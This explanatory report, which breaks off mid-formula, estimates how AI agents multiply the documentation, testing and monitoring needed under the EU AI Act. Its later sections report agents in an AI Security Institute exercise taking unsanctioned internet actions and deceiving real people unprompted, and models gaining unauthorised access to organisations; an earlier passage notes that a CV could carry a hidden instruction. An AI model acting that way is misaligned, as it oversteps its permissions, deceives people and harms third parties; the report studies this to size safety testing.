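# How autonomous AI agents change the volume of testing and monitoring that safety compliance requires

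## What safety compliance requires and what AI agents add

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a sequence of actions using tools, with little human involvement along the way. A tool is software the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a database, a browser or an email account. Businesses use agents to process invoices, answer customers, write and deploy code, and screen job applications. Safety compliance is the work an organisation does to show that an AI system is safe enough to use and meets applicable law. Most of this work is documenting the system, testing it, and monitoring it once it is in use.

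Engineers and lawyers developed the usual methods of safety testing and monitoring for products that rarely change and do one thing. An organisation that goes from three AI systems to three hundred agents might face a hundred times the work. The increase might be far larger if each agent also needs more testing, or only small if most of the evidence for one agent also applies to the next.

### From goal to action

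The boundary between agents and other AI is blurry. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define an agent, and the European Commission calls its own thinking on the subject "only preliminary" in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission does find broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in information from its environment and acts on it, for instance by calling a function in other software. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five traits: an agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider tool calls the main difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

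A hypothetical recruitment agent shows how these traits work together. An employer hiring a warehouse supervisor gives the agent the goal of assessing an application and arranging an interview if the applicant meets the requirements. The agent's language model first writes a plan to fetch the CV, compare it with the requirements, find an interview slot and write to the applicant. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool (the applicant database) and what to fetch from it (this person's CV). The model cannot open the database itself, so ordinary software around it reads the call, runs the query and adds the result to the model's input text.

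The CV lists a forklift licence with no expiry date. Nothing in the plan covers that, so the agent adds a step and messages the applicant to ask. The licence is valid. The agent then checks the manager's calendar and tries to book Tuesday at ten, but gets an error because somebody has just taken the slot. It books Wednesday instead, sends the invitation and records the outcome in the database.

If a recruiter gave the same CV to a chatbot that only answers, it would return a paragraph on how well the applicant fits. The recruiter would read the paragraph and do the messaging and booking, so a person would have a chance to notice a mistake before anything happened. An agent may act on the same mistake by sending a rejection, and the law firm Bristows points out that the email has already gone by the time anyone reviews what happened. Someone assessing the chatbot mainly has to judge its answers,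 but for an agent they must also examine the order of the steps, the choice of tool, the content of each call, and what followed when a call failed.

Measuring the volume of testing and monitoring requires two units, runs and configurations. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, including every action from start to finish. For an agent that handles job applications, one run might include everything from fetching the CV to recording the outcome. A second run on the same application may involve different actions, because language models usually generate their output with some randomness. A configuration is a particular combination of model, instructions, tools, memory and permissions. If the employer lets the agent write to a calendar that it could previously only read, that creates a new configuration, even though the model is unchanged. In larger agents, an orchestrator often divides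 the task among sub-agents, each of which may have its own instructions and tools.

### Documentation, testing and monitoring

The EU AI Act is a convenient main example because it covers all three kinds of work in one statute. It divides its heaviest duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk, between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority. For the recruitment agent, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the employer. Nannini and colleagues explain that a deployer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

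Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date, and Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For a chatbot, this record might be a list of questions and answers, but Bristows argues that an agent also needs an inventory of the external actions it can take and the people those actions can affect, a record of what it is and isn't allowed to do, and a trail that shows why it chose one tool over another. The model's written reasoning probably won't serve as that trail, because it may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

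The testing requirements come from Articles 9 and 15. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in its amended text, describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's whole life. The provider identifies the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, and tests the system. Tests may take place at any point in development but must happen before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Because the thresholds are probabilistic, the provider must show that errors stay below a level suited to the system's purpose, not that the system never errs. When a system's behaviour varies from run to run, showing this takes many runs.

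Article 15 adds accuracy, robustness (holding up under faults and unexpected inputs) and cybersecurity to what the provider must show. For an agent, cybersecurity includes permissions. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Somebody has to check that the surrounding software enforces that limit.

Once an AI system is in use, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires its provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, in enough depth to judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, and this will often apply to agents that hand work to one another. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively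 while it runs. Bristows sees a tension between this requirement and the main selling point of agents, which is reduced human involvement. If a person must approve every step, the approvals become a bottleneck, and busy teams grant them without proper review.

Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone markets it or puts it into service. A substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new assessment.

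Neither Article 9 nor Article 72 specifies how many tests to run or what share of activity to inspect. Tests must suit the intended purpose, and monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider therefore has to decide how much evidence to collect and be ready to defend that decision. Two providers with similar agents could end up with very different workloads without either being plainly wrong.

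### Which agents the duties cover, and from when

The Act can classify an AI system as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers said they postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The postponement covers the sections that contain Articles 9, 11, 12, 14 and 15. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but both measure a system against the postponed requirements, so their practical effect should begin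 on the same dates.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent that is revised often may soon lose the exemption.

Most agents are probably not high-risk. The European Commission considers most AI systems to pose limited to no risk, and the nine common types of agent that Nannini and colleagues list are consistent with that view. Only two of the nine, recruitment and clinical agents, are classified as high-risk unconditionally. Customer service, finance, IT operations and research agents become high-risk if they feed into certain decisions or run critical infrastructure, while coding, sales and personal assistant agents are listed with lighter duties only. Because the list covers types of agent rather than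 agents in use, it can't show what percentage are high-risk. It does show that classification depends on what an agent is used for rather than on its technology. An agent that ranks applicants and one that summarises meeting notes can share the same architecture, but only the first needs a conformity assessment.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on how the provider describes it. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classification, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives several of their recruitment examples. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a person has already chosen could be exempt, but one that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk. A tool that filters and ranks candidates would also be high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. A tool that checks a job advert for discriminatory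 wording would not be. If a provider markets a general-purpose system for any use and does not exclude high-risk ones, the high-risk uses count as part of its intended purpose under the draft. A provider with vague marketing could therefore face the full set of high-risk duties for an agent that most customers use for meeting notes.

The recruitment agent clearly falls under Annex III, because point 4(a) covers screening applicants. Its provider will normally carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, the European Parliament and Council give outside assessment bodies a role only in biometrics. More recruitment agents would therefore add work for the companies that build them before any outside assessor ran short of capacity.

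### Why the main review comes before release

The Act grew out of EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer assesses a design once and then sells many copies. The Omnibus still follows that logic. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the cut-off date, later units are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

A single review can cover years of use if the product meets three conditions. The product must stay fixed, so that customers run the same version the assessor examined. It must have a stated purpose, so that the assessor has a standard to test against. And the range of inputs must be known well enough for a sample to represent the rest. A program that only scores CVs nearly meets all three conditions. Its provider can freeze a version, define a good score, gather several thousand CVs like those customers will receive, and expect the results to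 hold until the software or the labour market changes.

Each condition is harder to meet with agents. Bristows describes conformity assessment as built for "a single, fixed product assessed at a point in time", whereas an agent can gain tools, permissions and memory after that point. A general assistant's purpose is as broad as its users' requests. An agent's inputs include whatever its tools return, such as web pages, error messages or another agent's output. Articles 9 and 72 of the Act continue to apply after release, but release still depends on the conformity assessment. How much a review at fixed points can establish about an agent is a separate question.

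### Counting the work

Two formulas put the workload into quantities that an organisation can estimate. The first concerns testing:

*Yearly test runs = systems × configurations × runs per configuration × (1 + re-tests per year)*

Systems are the separate products an organisation has to assess. Whether an orchestrator and its sub-agents make up one system or several is a legal question. Configurations are the versions of each system that need their own tests, and runs per configuration is the number of attempts needed to support a claim about one configuration. The 1 in the last factor is the first round of tests. A re-test in the formula means a full repeat of the tests, so a provider who repeats a fifth of them after a change should count that as 0.2 of a re-test.

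The second concerns activity in use:

*Monitoring work = actions × share inspected × effort per inspection*

If actions are counted per day and each inspection is timed in minutes, the inspection effort is measured in minutes per day. This effort differs greatly depending on whether a person or a program does the inspecting. Documentation has no formula of its own, but it grows mainly with the number of systems and configurations because it describes them.

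Because the factors multiply, doubling all four in the first formula raises the number of test runs sixteenfold. But the factors need not all grow together. An employer that runs a thousand copies of one agent in the same configuration has a thousand times as many actions to monitor, but no more configurations to test. One that adds a tool to a rarely used agent has a new configuration to test but few extra actions to monitor. Some factors can also fall as others rise, as when the provider inspects a smaller share of a larger number of actions. How much work agents add therefore depends on which factors grow and whether anything limits the others.

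The recruitment agent can serve as the example for calculations throughout this report. All its figures are assumed round numbers, not data from a real product. Suppose it has one orchestrator and four sub-agents, which screen CVs, score applicants, question them by chat, and handle interview bookings and letters. Between them they have 12 tools, including the applicant database, the calendar and the email account. The agent handles 2,000 applications a day, each in a separate run of 25 actions, for a total of 50,000 actions a day.

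## How many agents, tools and systems need documenting

The number of systems is the first factor in the testing formula, and each high-risk system also needs its own technical documentation. Published figures on the growth of agents usually measure survey respondents, assistants that employees use, or software downloads, rather than systems. Any of these can grow tenfold without adding a conformity assessment.

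### Counts of agents and tools

Large companies account for most of the recent growth in agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among respondents from smaller organisations.

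According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. About 36% came from the larger organisations, so the 40% is based on roughly 620 people. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. A share of respondents is a poor guide to the number of agents, because a company that goes from ten agents to a thousand still counts as one "yes".

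The breakdown by business function is more useful for compliance. According to IDM, 12% of all respondents are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, compared with 3% in manufacturing. Nannini and colleagues classify none of the three leading uses as high-risk by default, so much of the growth may be in agents that never need a conformity assessment.

On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of British financial firms with more detail on what agents are allowed to do. According to the summary in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out themselves. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy, so many of the systems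 behind the 80% may not be agents in the strict sense. The firms that took part may also differ from the rest of the sector.

Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, a trade-press report, says the Bank of England has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees. The Bank expects to have 5,000 agents, which would be almost one for every employee.

Tools are easier to count than agents because developers publish many of them openly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, then used a language model to remove entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools.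 That left 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The average server offered about nine tools.

A language model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. As a check, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time. Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use.

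"Use" here means downloads, and Stein could match only a fifth of the servers to download figures. A download shows that somebody installed the software, but not how often, if ever, an agent then called the tool. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools account for 65% of downloads but only 36% of the tools that exist, while 51% of existing tools can only read.

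The downloads also do not represent the whole economy. Software development and other IT work accounts for 90% of them, so they are a poor guide to how many agents screen applicants or assess credit. They do show a change in the kind of tool an organisation has to describe. An agent that can only read a calendar might give a user wrong information, but one that can also write to it might cancel forty interviews, and the organisation has to record that risk and the control against it.

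The supply of tools may also grow faster than people can review it. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in the servers' public histories, such as commit messages that credit an AI system as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method misses AI help that left no trace, so the true shares are probably higher. A company does not have to document every tool that exists, but its developers now have many more to choose from and can make their own with little effort.

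### When several agents make one system

Even if the EU AI Act applied to all of the Bank of England's 2,000 agents, only the high-risk ones would need a conformity assessment. Nearly every employee has an agent, so most of the agents presumably do low-risk work such as summarising documents.

Splitting a task among more agents doesn't necessarily create more systems either. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat a combined configuration that serves a high-risk purpose as one system. On that reading, the orchestrator and four sub-agents in the recruitment example need one conformity assessment and one technical file between them. The file has to cover the sub-agent that books interviews, even though booking meetings is not high-risk in itself. It can also cover failures in the hand-offs between agents that no sub-agent's own file would include.

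Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and the final wording could differ from the draft. A different rule would matter most to companies that build a product from several suppliers' agents, because they would have to work out where one system ends and the next begins.

The count changes if the software company also sells a sub-agent separately. The sub-agent then has its own buyers and stated purpose, so it is a separate system, classified by that purpose. Suppose the company sells its applicant-scoring sub-agent to employers who already have other recruitment software. The company now has two high-risk systems to assess, and the sub-agent appears in the documentation for both.

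The booking sub-agent is harder to classify. Nannini and colleagues place interview scheduling under the Act's recruitment heading when it depends on applicants' attributes. A separate product that offers everyone the next free slot would probably fall outside that heading, but one that offers the earliest slots to the applicants with the best scores would probably be high-risk.

Some sub-agents will come from another supplier. The recruitment company still has to document the combined system, but it cannot inspect everything inside the part it bought. Article 25(4) of the Act requires suppliers of components to assist the provider of a high-risk system. The company would want that assistance written into the contract before it builds the sub-agent into its product, because a supplier that has already been paid has less reason to answer detailed questions.

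A single agent can also require more documentation than a count of agents would suggest. A company that sells a general agent platform may not know how customers will use it. Nannini and colleagues say the company can either exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare, both in its contracts and by technical means, or design for the most demanding use it can reasonably foresee. Exclusion appears cheaper, but the company would need some evidence that the technical block works. If a customer builds a CV screener on the platform anyway, the company could still become subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

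The number of customers has less effect on how many systems the provider must document. If fifty employers buy the recruitment agent in the same configuration, the software company still has one system to document. Each employer also has its own duties as a deployer and must know which of its databases and mailboxes the agent can reach. More customers therefore mean more records in total, but employers are responsible for most of the additional ones.

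### The inventory behind the file

A technical file can only be as complete as the provider's knowledge of what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that a provider should begin with a complete list of what the agent can do outside itself, which data and systems it uses, and whose rights are at stake. They consider this inventory more important than classifying the agent's architecture, because the applicable law depends on what the agent does and whom it affects.

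Four of the recruitment agent's 12 tools might have the following entries. As with all figures for this agent, the details are assumptions.

| Tool | External actions | Data | Connected system | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant database | Reads CVs; writes scores and outcomes | CVs, contact details, scores | Employer's recruitment software | Applicants |
| Calendar | Books and moves interviews | Appointments, applicants' names | Employer's calendar service | Applicants, hiring managers |
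| Email account | Sends invitations and rejections | Contact details, outcomes | Employer's mail server | Applicants |
| Chat channel | Asks applicants questions | Answers, which may mention health or family | Messaging service | Applicants |

The tool inventory has four headings for each of 12 tools, or 48 fields. Each of the five agents also needs an entry with its model, instructions, memory and the agents it hands work to. Another entry for the whole system covers its purpose, legal classification, human oversight arrangements and monitoring plan. That makes 18 entries: one for the system, five for the agents and 12 for the tools.

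The provider also has to record which agent may call which tool. Five agents and 12 tools give 60 possible permissions, most of which should be denied. For example, the sub-agent that scores applicants has no reason to send email. Adding a thirteenth tool would take little paperwork, since it would mean four more fields and five more permissions. This covers only the work of recording the entries and assumes that somebody already knows what to enter.

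Some risks become visible only when the provider looks at the entries together. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance from February 2026 in which the Spanish data protection authority adopted the rule of thumb that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. The recruitment agent combines all three. One sub-agent reads CVs written by strangers, another works with applicants' personal details, and a third sends rejections. Each might pass if the provider checked it alone, but an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that affects the sub-agent reading it and, through it, the one sending rejections.

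Tools with open-ended uses are harder to put in a table. If the provider adds a web browser so that the agent can check whether a forklift licence is genuine, the column for connected systems could include any website. Stein gives a similar example in which ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code-execution tool with the right access token. An agent may therefore still be able to open the Drive even if the inventory lists no Google Drive tool.

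The provider can make the browser's entry specific by restricting the tool, for example by limiting it to the licensing authority's website and giving it no stored passwords. Otherwise the entry has to cover more possible actions than anyone can list. In Stein's data, tools that give access to open environments, such as a browser or a whole computer, make up 14% of tools but 45% of downloads, and they account for much of the shift towards action. The number of tools may therefore understate the documentation work, since one unrestricted browser may take more effort to describe than all 12 tools in the original recruitment agent.

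### How one tool brings in another law

From the start, the recruitment agent falls under the EU AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has its own rules on automated decisions about people. Suppose the agent's email tool can only send messages at first. Applicants reply with questions and requests for new dates, so the provider also lets the agent read the inbox.

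The agent still has 12 tools, but it now processes the content of other people's messages. A developer might see this change as a single line in a settings file. Nannini and colleagues say that the change brings in Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, in addition to the GDPR. The provider has to find out whose consent it needs to read the messages, or whether the law allows the reading on another ground.

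Other additions would bring in other laws. If the agent reimbursed applicants' train fares through a payment service, the provider would have to consider the EU's payment rules. Changing how the agent is sold can also bring in another law, even without a new tool. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, may not cover an agent offered only as a web service, but it probably covers a version that employers install on their own computers.

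The customer's sector matters too. A company that supplies a customer-service agent to a bank may count as a technology supplier under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on keeping financial firms' computer systems running. The bank would then pass some of the law's requirements on to the company through their contract. The law would not apply if the company supplied the same agent to a furniture shop.

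Nannini and colleagues count at least ten EU laws that may apply to an agent alongside the AI Act. In their judgement, the GDPR applies to nearly every agent. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other intermediaries, is likely to apply to many agents that run as web services. Laws for particular sectors, such as medical devices, rarely apply but have serious consequences when they do. These judgements are about current products and are not based on a count of real cases.

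Complying with ten laws also takes less than ten times the paperwork, because some of the same information can be used for more than one law. If a high-risk AI system meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. However, those security requirements don't address accuracy or human oversight, and some categories of product need a separate outside assessment of their security. The inventory's fields on data and affected people can also be used in both the AI Act file and the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for riskier processing.

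The provider can therefore write much of the inventory once and check it against several laws. Additional laws mostly add more checking, which someone must repeat when a tool or permission changes.

### What firms have on record

The FCA, a British financial regulator, has looked at how well firms document their AI. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from its supervision. According to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made their decisions hard to audit. Others had deployed AI tools before adding governance, and their staff had no clear route for raising risks when they emerged.

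The findings show that such gaps exist in a heavily regulated industry, but not how common they are, since "some firms" could mean three or thirty. They also concern AI in general rather than agents specifically. A firm that struggles to document a chatbot will probably find an agent with a dozen tools harder to document.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA's examples add no new requirements. The examples cover a broad range of software, including AI that a firm builds, buys, or receives as part of another system. The last group is the easiest to overlook. If a supplier adds an agent to accounting software that a firm already uses, the firm may never decide to adopt an agent, and nobody may think to record it.

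The FCA issued separate guidance on agents in November 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, regulated firms should be able to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create and which controls those risks require. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it.

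A firm can hardly show this for agents it doesn't know it has. In practice, it would need a central register with a line for each agent, listing its owner, purpose, supplier, tools and degree of autonomy. The number of agents matters here, because an employer with 2,000 agents has to find them and then fill in up to 2,000 lines. Each line takes far less work than a technical file, and the register helps the employer identify the few agents that need one.

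Many firms have little first-hand knowledge of the systems that matter most to them. The Legal 500 reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey, other companies supplied 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contractual arrangements.

### What agents can share

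Relying on a vendor's documentation can be reasonable. Most agents run on models from a few developers, and many use the same popular tools. If the developer of a model or tool documented it once, thousands of companies could use that documentation, and the work would grow much more slowly than the number of agents.

The Act supports this for models. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply technical documentation, which a company building an agent on the model can obtain instead of writing its own. The same could work for tools. Stein identified 8,469 tools from official servers, which are published by registered companies such as PayPal or Google. These tools are about 5% of all those in the study, but official servers received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Good descriptions from a fairly small group of companies would therefore cover the servers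 that account for more than half of downloads.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that an organisation arrange its inventory as a hierarchy. A business area such as recruitment contains processes, each process contains types of decision, and each type of decision contains an agent's individual actions. An action inherits the risk profile, applicable laws and responsible people from the levels above it unless somebody enters an exception. A new agent that sends interview invitations would therefore start with most of its entries filled in.

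But a large part of each entry depends on what the agent is for. One agent might use an email tool to send meeting notes and another might use it to send rejections. The tool accepts the same calls from both, so one description of those calls and the software that carries them out can serve both agents. The agents still differ in the data they use, the people they affect, the harm a mistake could cause, and the need for a person to approve the message. A shared entry could record that the tool can send to any address, but each provider would have to decide which addresses its own agent may use.

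Model documentation has the same limit. If a model's developer warns that it handles some dialects of English poorly, a company that uses the model to sort invoices can probably note the warning and do nothing more. The recruitment provider, however, has to find out whether applicants who write in those dialects get lower scores. Nannini and colleagues say that providers must include a model's known limitations in their own risk management. Legal roles under the GDPR may also vary between customers, since a provider has to establish whether it or the customer decides why and how the agent uses personal data.

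In a rough calculation, sharing fields between ten products cuts the number a company has to fill in by 45%. Suppose each product has the recruitment agent's 12 tools, with four fields per tool. Without sharing, the company fills in 480 fields. If the fields for actions and connected systems are the same in every product, it fills in those 24 once. It still fills in the other 24, for data and affected people, separately for each product, so the total is 264. With more products the reduction approaches half but never reaches it, because half of the fields depend on the use.

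The even split is an assumption, and some fields take more effort than others. If describing a complicated tool is the slowest part, sharing saves more than half of the time. It saves less if the hardest part is working out how the agent affects people, which seems likely for recruitment. Either way, the total grows with the number of different uses.

Classification could save more work, because if only one of the ten products is high-risk, the company needs one full technical file instead of ten. It still needs an inventory of the other nine that is detailed enough to support their classification and to comply with the GDPR. A company that sells ten versions of the recruitment agent for ten different kinds of job would not save any work this way, because all ten would be high-risk.

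Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a vendor describes a tool as read-only and a later version can delete records, every inventory that relies on that description is wrong. Similarly, Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it. A company that relies on a shared entry therefore needs to check which version the entry describes, who will report changes, and whether the tests behind it suit the company's own use.

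## How many test runs one agent needs

Shared documentation can describe a model or a tool, but a provider still has to test how its own agent behaves. If the provider sets a stricter threshold under Article 9, it needs more test runs. Suppose the recruitment agent's provider requires that serious mistakes, such as rejecting a qualified applicant or writing to the wrong person, occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications. At 2,000 applications a day, the agent could still make almost two such mistakes daily.

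If the provider runs the agent once on each of 300 test applications and finds no mistakes, that is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The agent might fail on the same applications in a later run, and 300 runs have only a 26% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

### Why identical runs differ

Conventional software testing assumes that repeating a test gives the same result. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists this among five assumptions that agents break, and argues that testers have to establish how much variation is acceptable. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors and delays in the environment as sources of variation, in addition to randomness in the model's output.

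*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used 60,000 runs to measure how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, asks agents to repair 500 faults in real software. The study combined three models with two scaffolds (the software around a model that carries out its tool calls) and two randomness settings, and ran each combination on the whole benchmark ten times. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the computers that run a model don't always perform a calculation in exactly the same way. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

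Average scores don't show much of the variation between attempts. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for more than a third of the tasks. A stronger agent was more consistent, but it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time.

Agents' results vary similarly between runs in work other than software repair, which has little in common with recruitment. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two models on 79 cybersecurity tasks. Across repeated attempts, one model had both passes and failures on 49% of the tasks,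 and the other on 57%.

Such variation is a problem for an employer because two people with equivalent CVs could receive different decisions. It also makes choosing between agents difficult. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between identical runs than between the six pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two agents on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

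### From clean runs to a failure rate

A compliance test usually has to show that failures are rare, which takes a different calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a run fails. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The provider wants enough runs that an agent with a failure rate of *p* or worse would get through them all at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

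*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

For small *p*, the result is close to 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The last column below applies each rate to the recruitment agent's assumed 2,000 applications a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Mistakes a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 200 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 20 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 |
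| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.2 |

The recruitment provider therefore needs 2,995 runs without a failure, for one configuration. Each further zero in the claim multiplies the work by ten.

The 95% describes how often the test would catch an agent that fails too often, not the chance that this particular agent is safe. The test can also reject agents that meet the requirement. An agent that fails once in 2,000 applications has half the allowed failure rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

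A provider can make the test fairer by allowing some failures and running more tests. Allowing one failure takes about 4,740 runs, and allowing two takes about 6,300. The provider has to set the limit before testing, since otherwise it could raise the limit each time the agent failed. Repairing the agent after a failure creates a new configuration, so the earlier clean runs no longer count in full.

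Most published agent tests use far fewer runs, but they usually measure something else. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate levelled off after five attempts per task. That may be enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but five clean runs alone rule out only failure rates above 45%.

### How errors add up over 25 steps

A failure rate per application can be much higher than the failure rate per step. Suppose each of the recruitment agent's 25 actions has a 0.1% chance of a serious error. The chance of completing all 25 without one is 0.999²⁵, or about 97.5%, so about 2.5% of applications contain an error. At 2,000 applications a day, that affects roughly 49 people daily.

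To keep failures below 1 in 1,000 applications, each action would have to fail less than about once in 25,000 times. Testing the actions separately would not reduce the work, because showing a rate that low takes about 74,900 actions without a failure, which is about the number in 2,995 complete runs.

The calculation treats every error as independent and final. An agent can recover from some errors, for example by booking another calendar slot when it finds the first has gone, but other errors spread. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a run can lead to high-impact actions later. If the CV-screening sub-agent misreads the expiry date on a forklift licence, the scoring sub-agent may work perfectly and still reject a qualified person. The provider therefore needs to test complete runs as well as each part, because a test that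 gives the scoring sub-agent a correct date would never show this failure.

### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations and involved deception that nobody had asked for. AISI found no evidence that they caused harm.

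Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, a rate that even a fairly small test will probably reveal. If the true rate had been 1%, AISI would have had about a 71% chance of seeing any such behaviour in 122 runs. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been about 11%.

The 8% is also an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without an incident rule out only incident rates above 28%. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether those five models are safer.

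The 8% figure also can't be applied to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of the safety filters that normally accompany the models. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour would be under other conditions.

### When the assumptions fail

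The run-count formula assumes that runs are independent, the tasks represent real use, and the tester recognises every failure, but none of these assumptions held in the AISI exercise.

One agent in the exercise left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, which changed the likely results of their runs. In the recruitment test, bookings from earlier runs could similarly affect later ones if the provider doesn't empty the test calendar and mailbox after every run.

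A shared fault can also link runs that never exchange anything. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three, or about 1 in 47,000, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. At that rate, a test of 2,995 runs would have only about a 6% chance of showing such an event. But a misconfigured test environment had made the access possible, so the rate depends heavily on how many runs used the faulty set-up. Another 100,000 runs in a correct environment might never have shown the problem.

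Repeating the same tasks creates a less obvious dependence. Suppose the provider has only 300 test applications and runs each ten times. If the agent handles an application correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the 3,000 runs contain less information than 3,000 different applications would. A standard correction is:

*Effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

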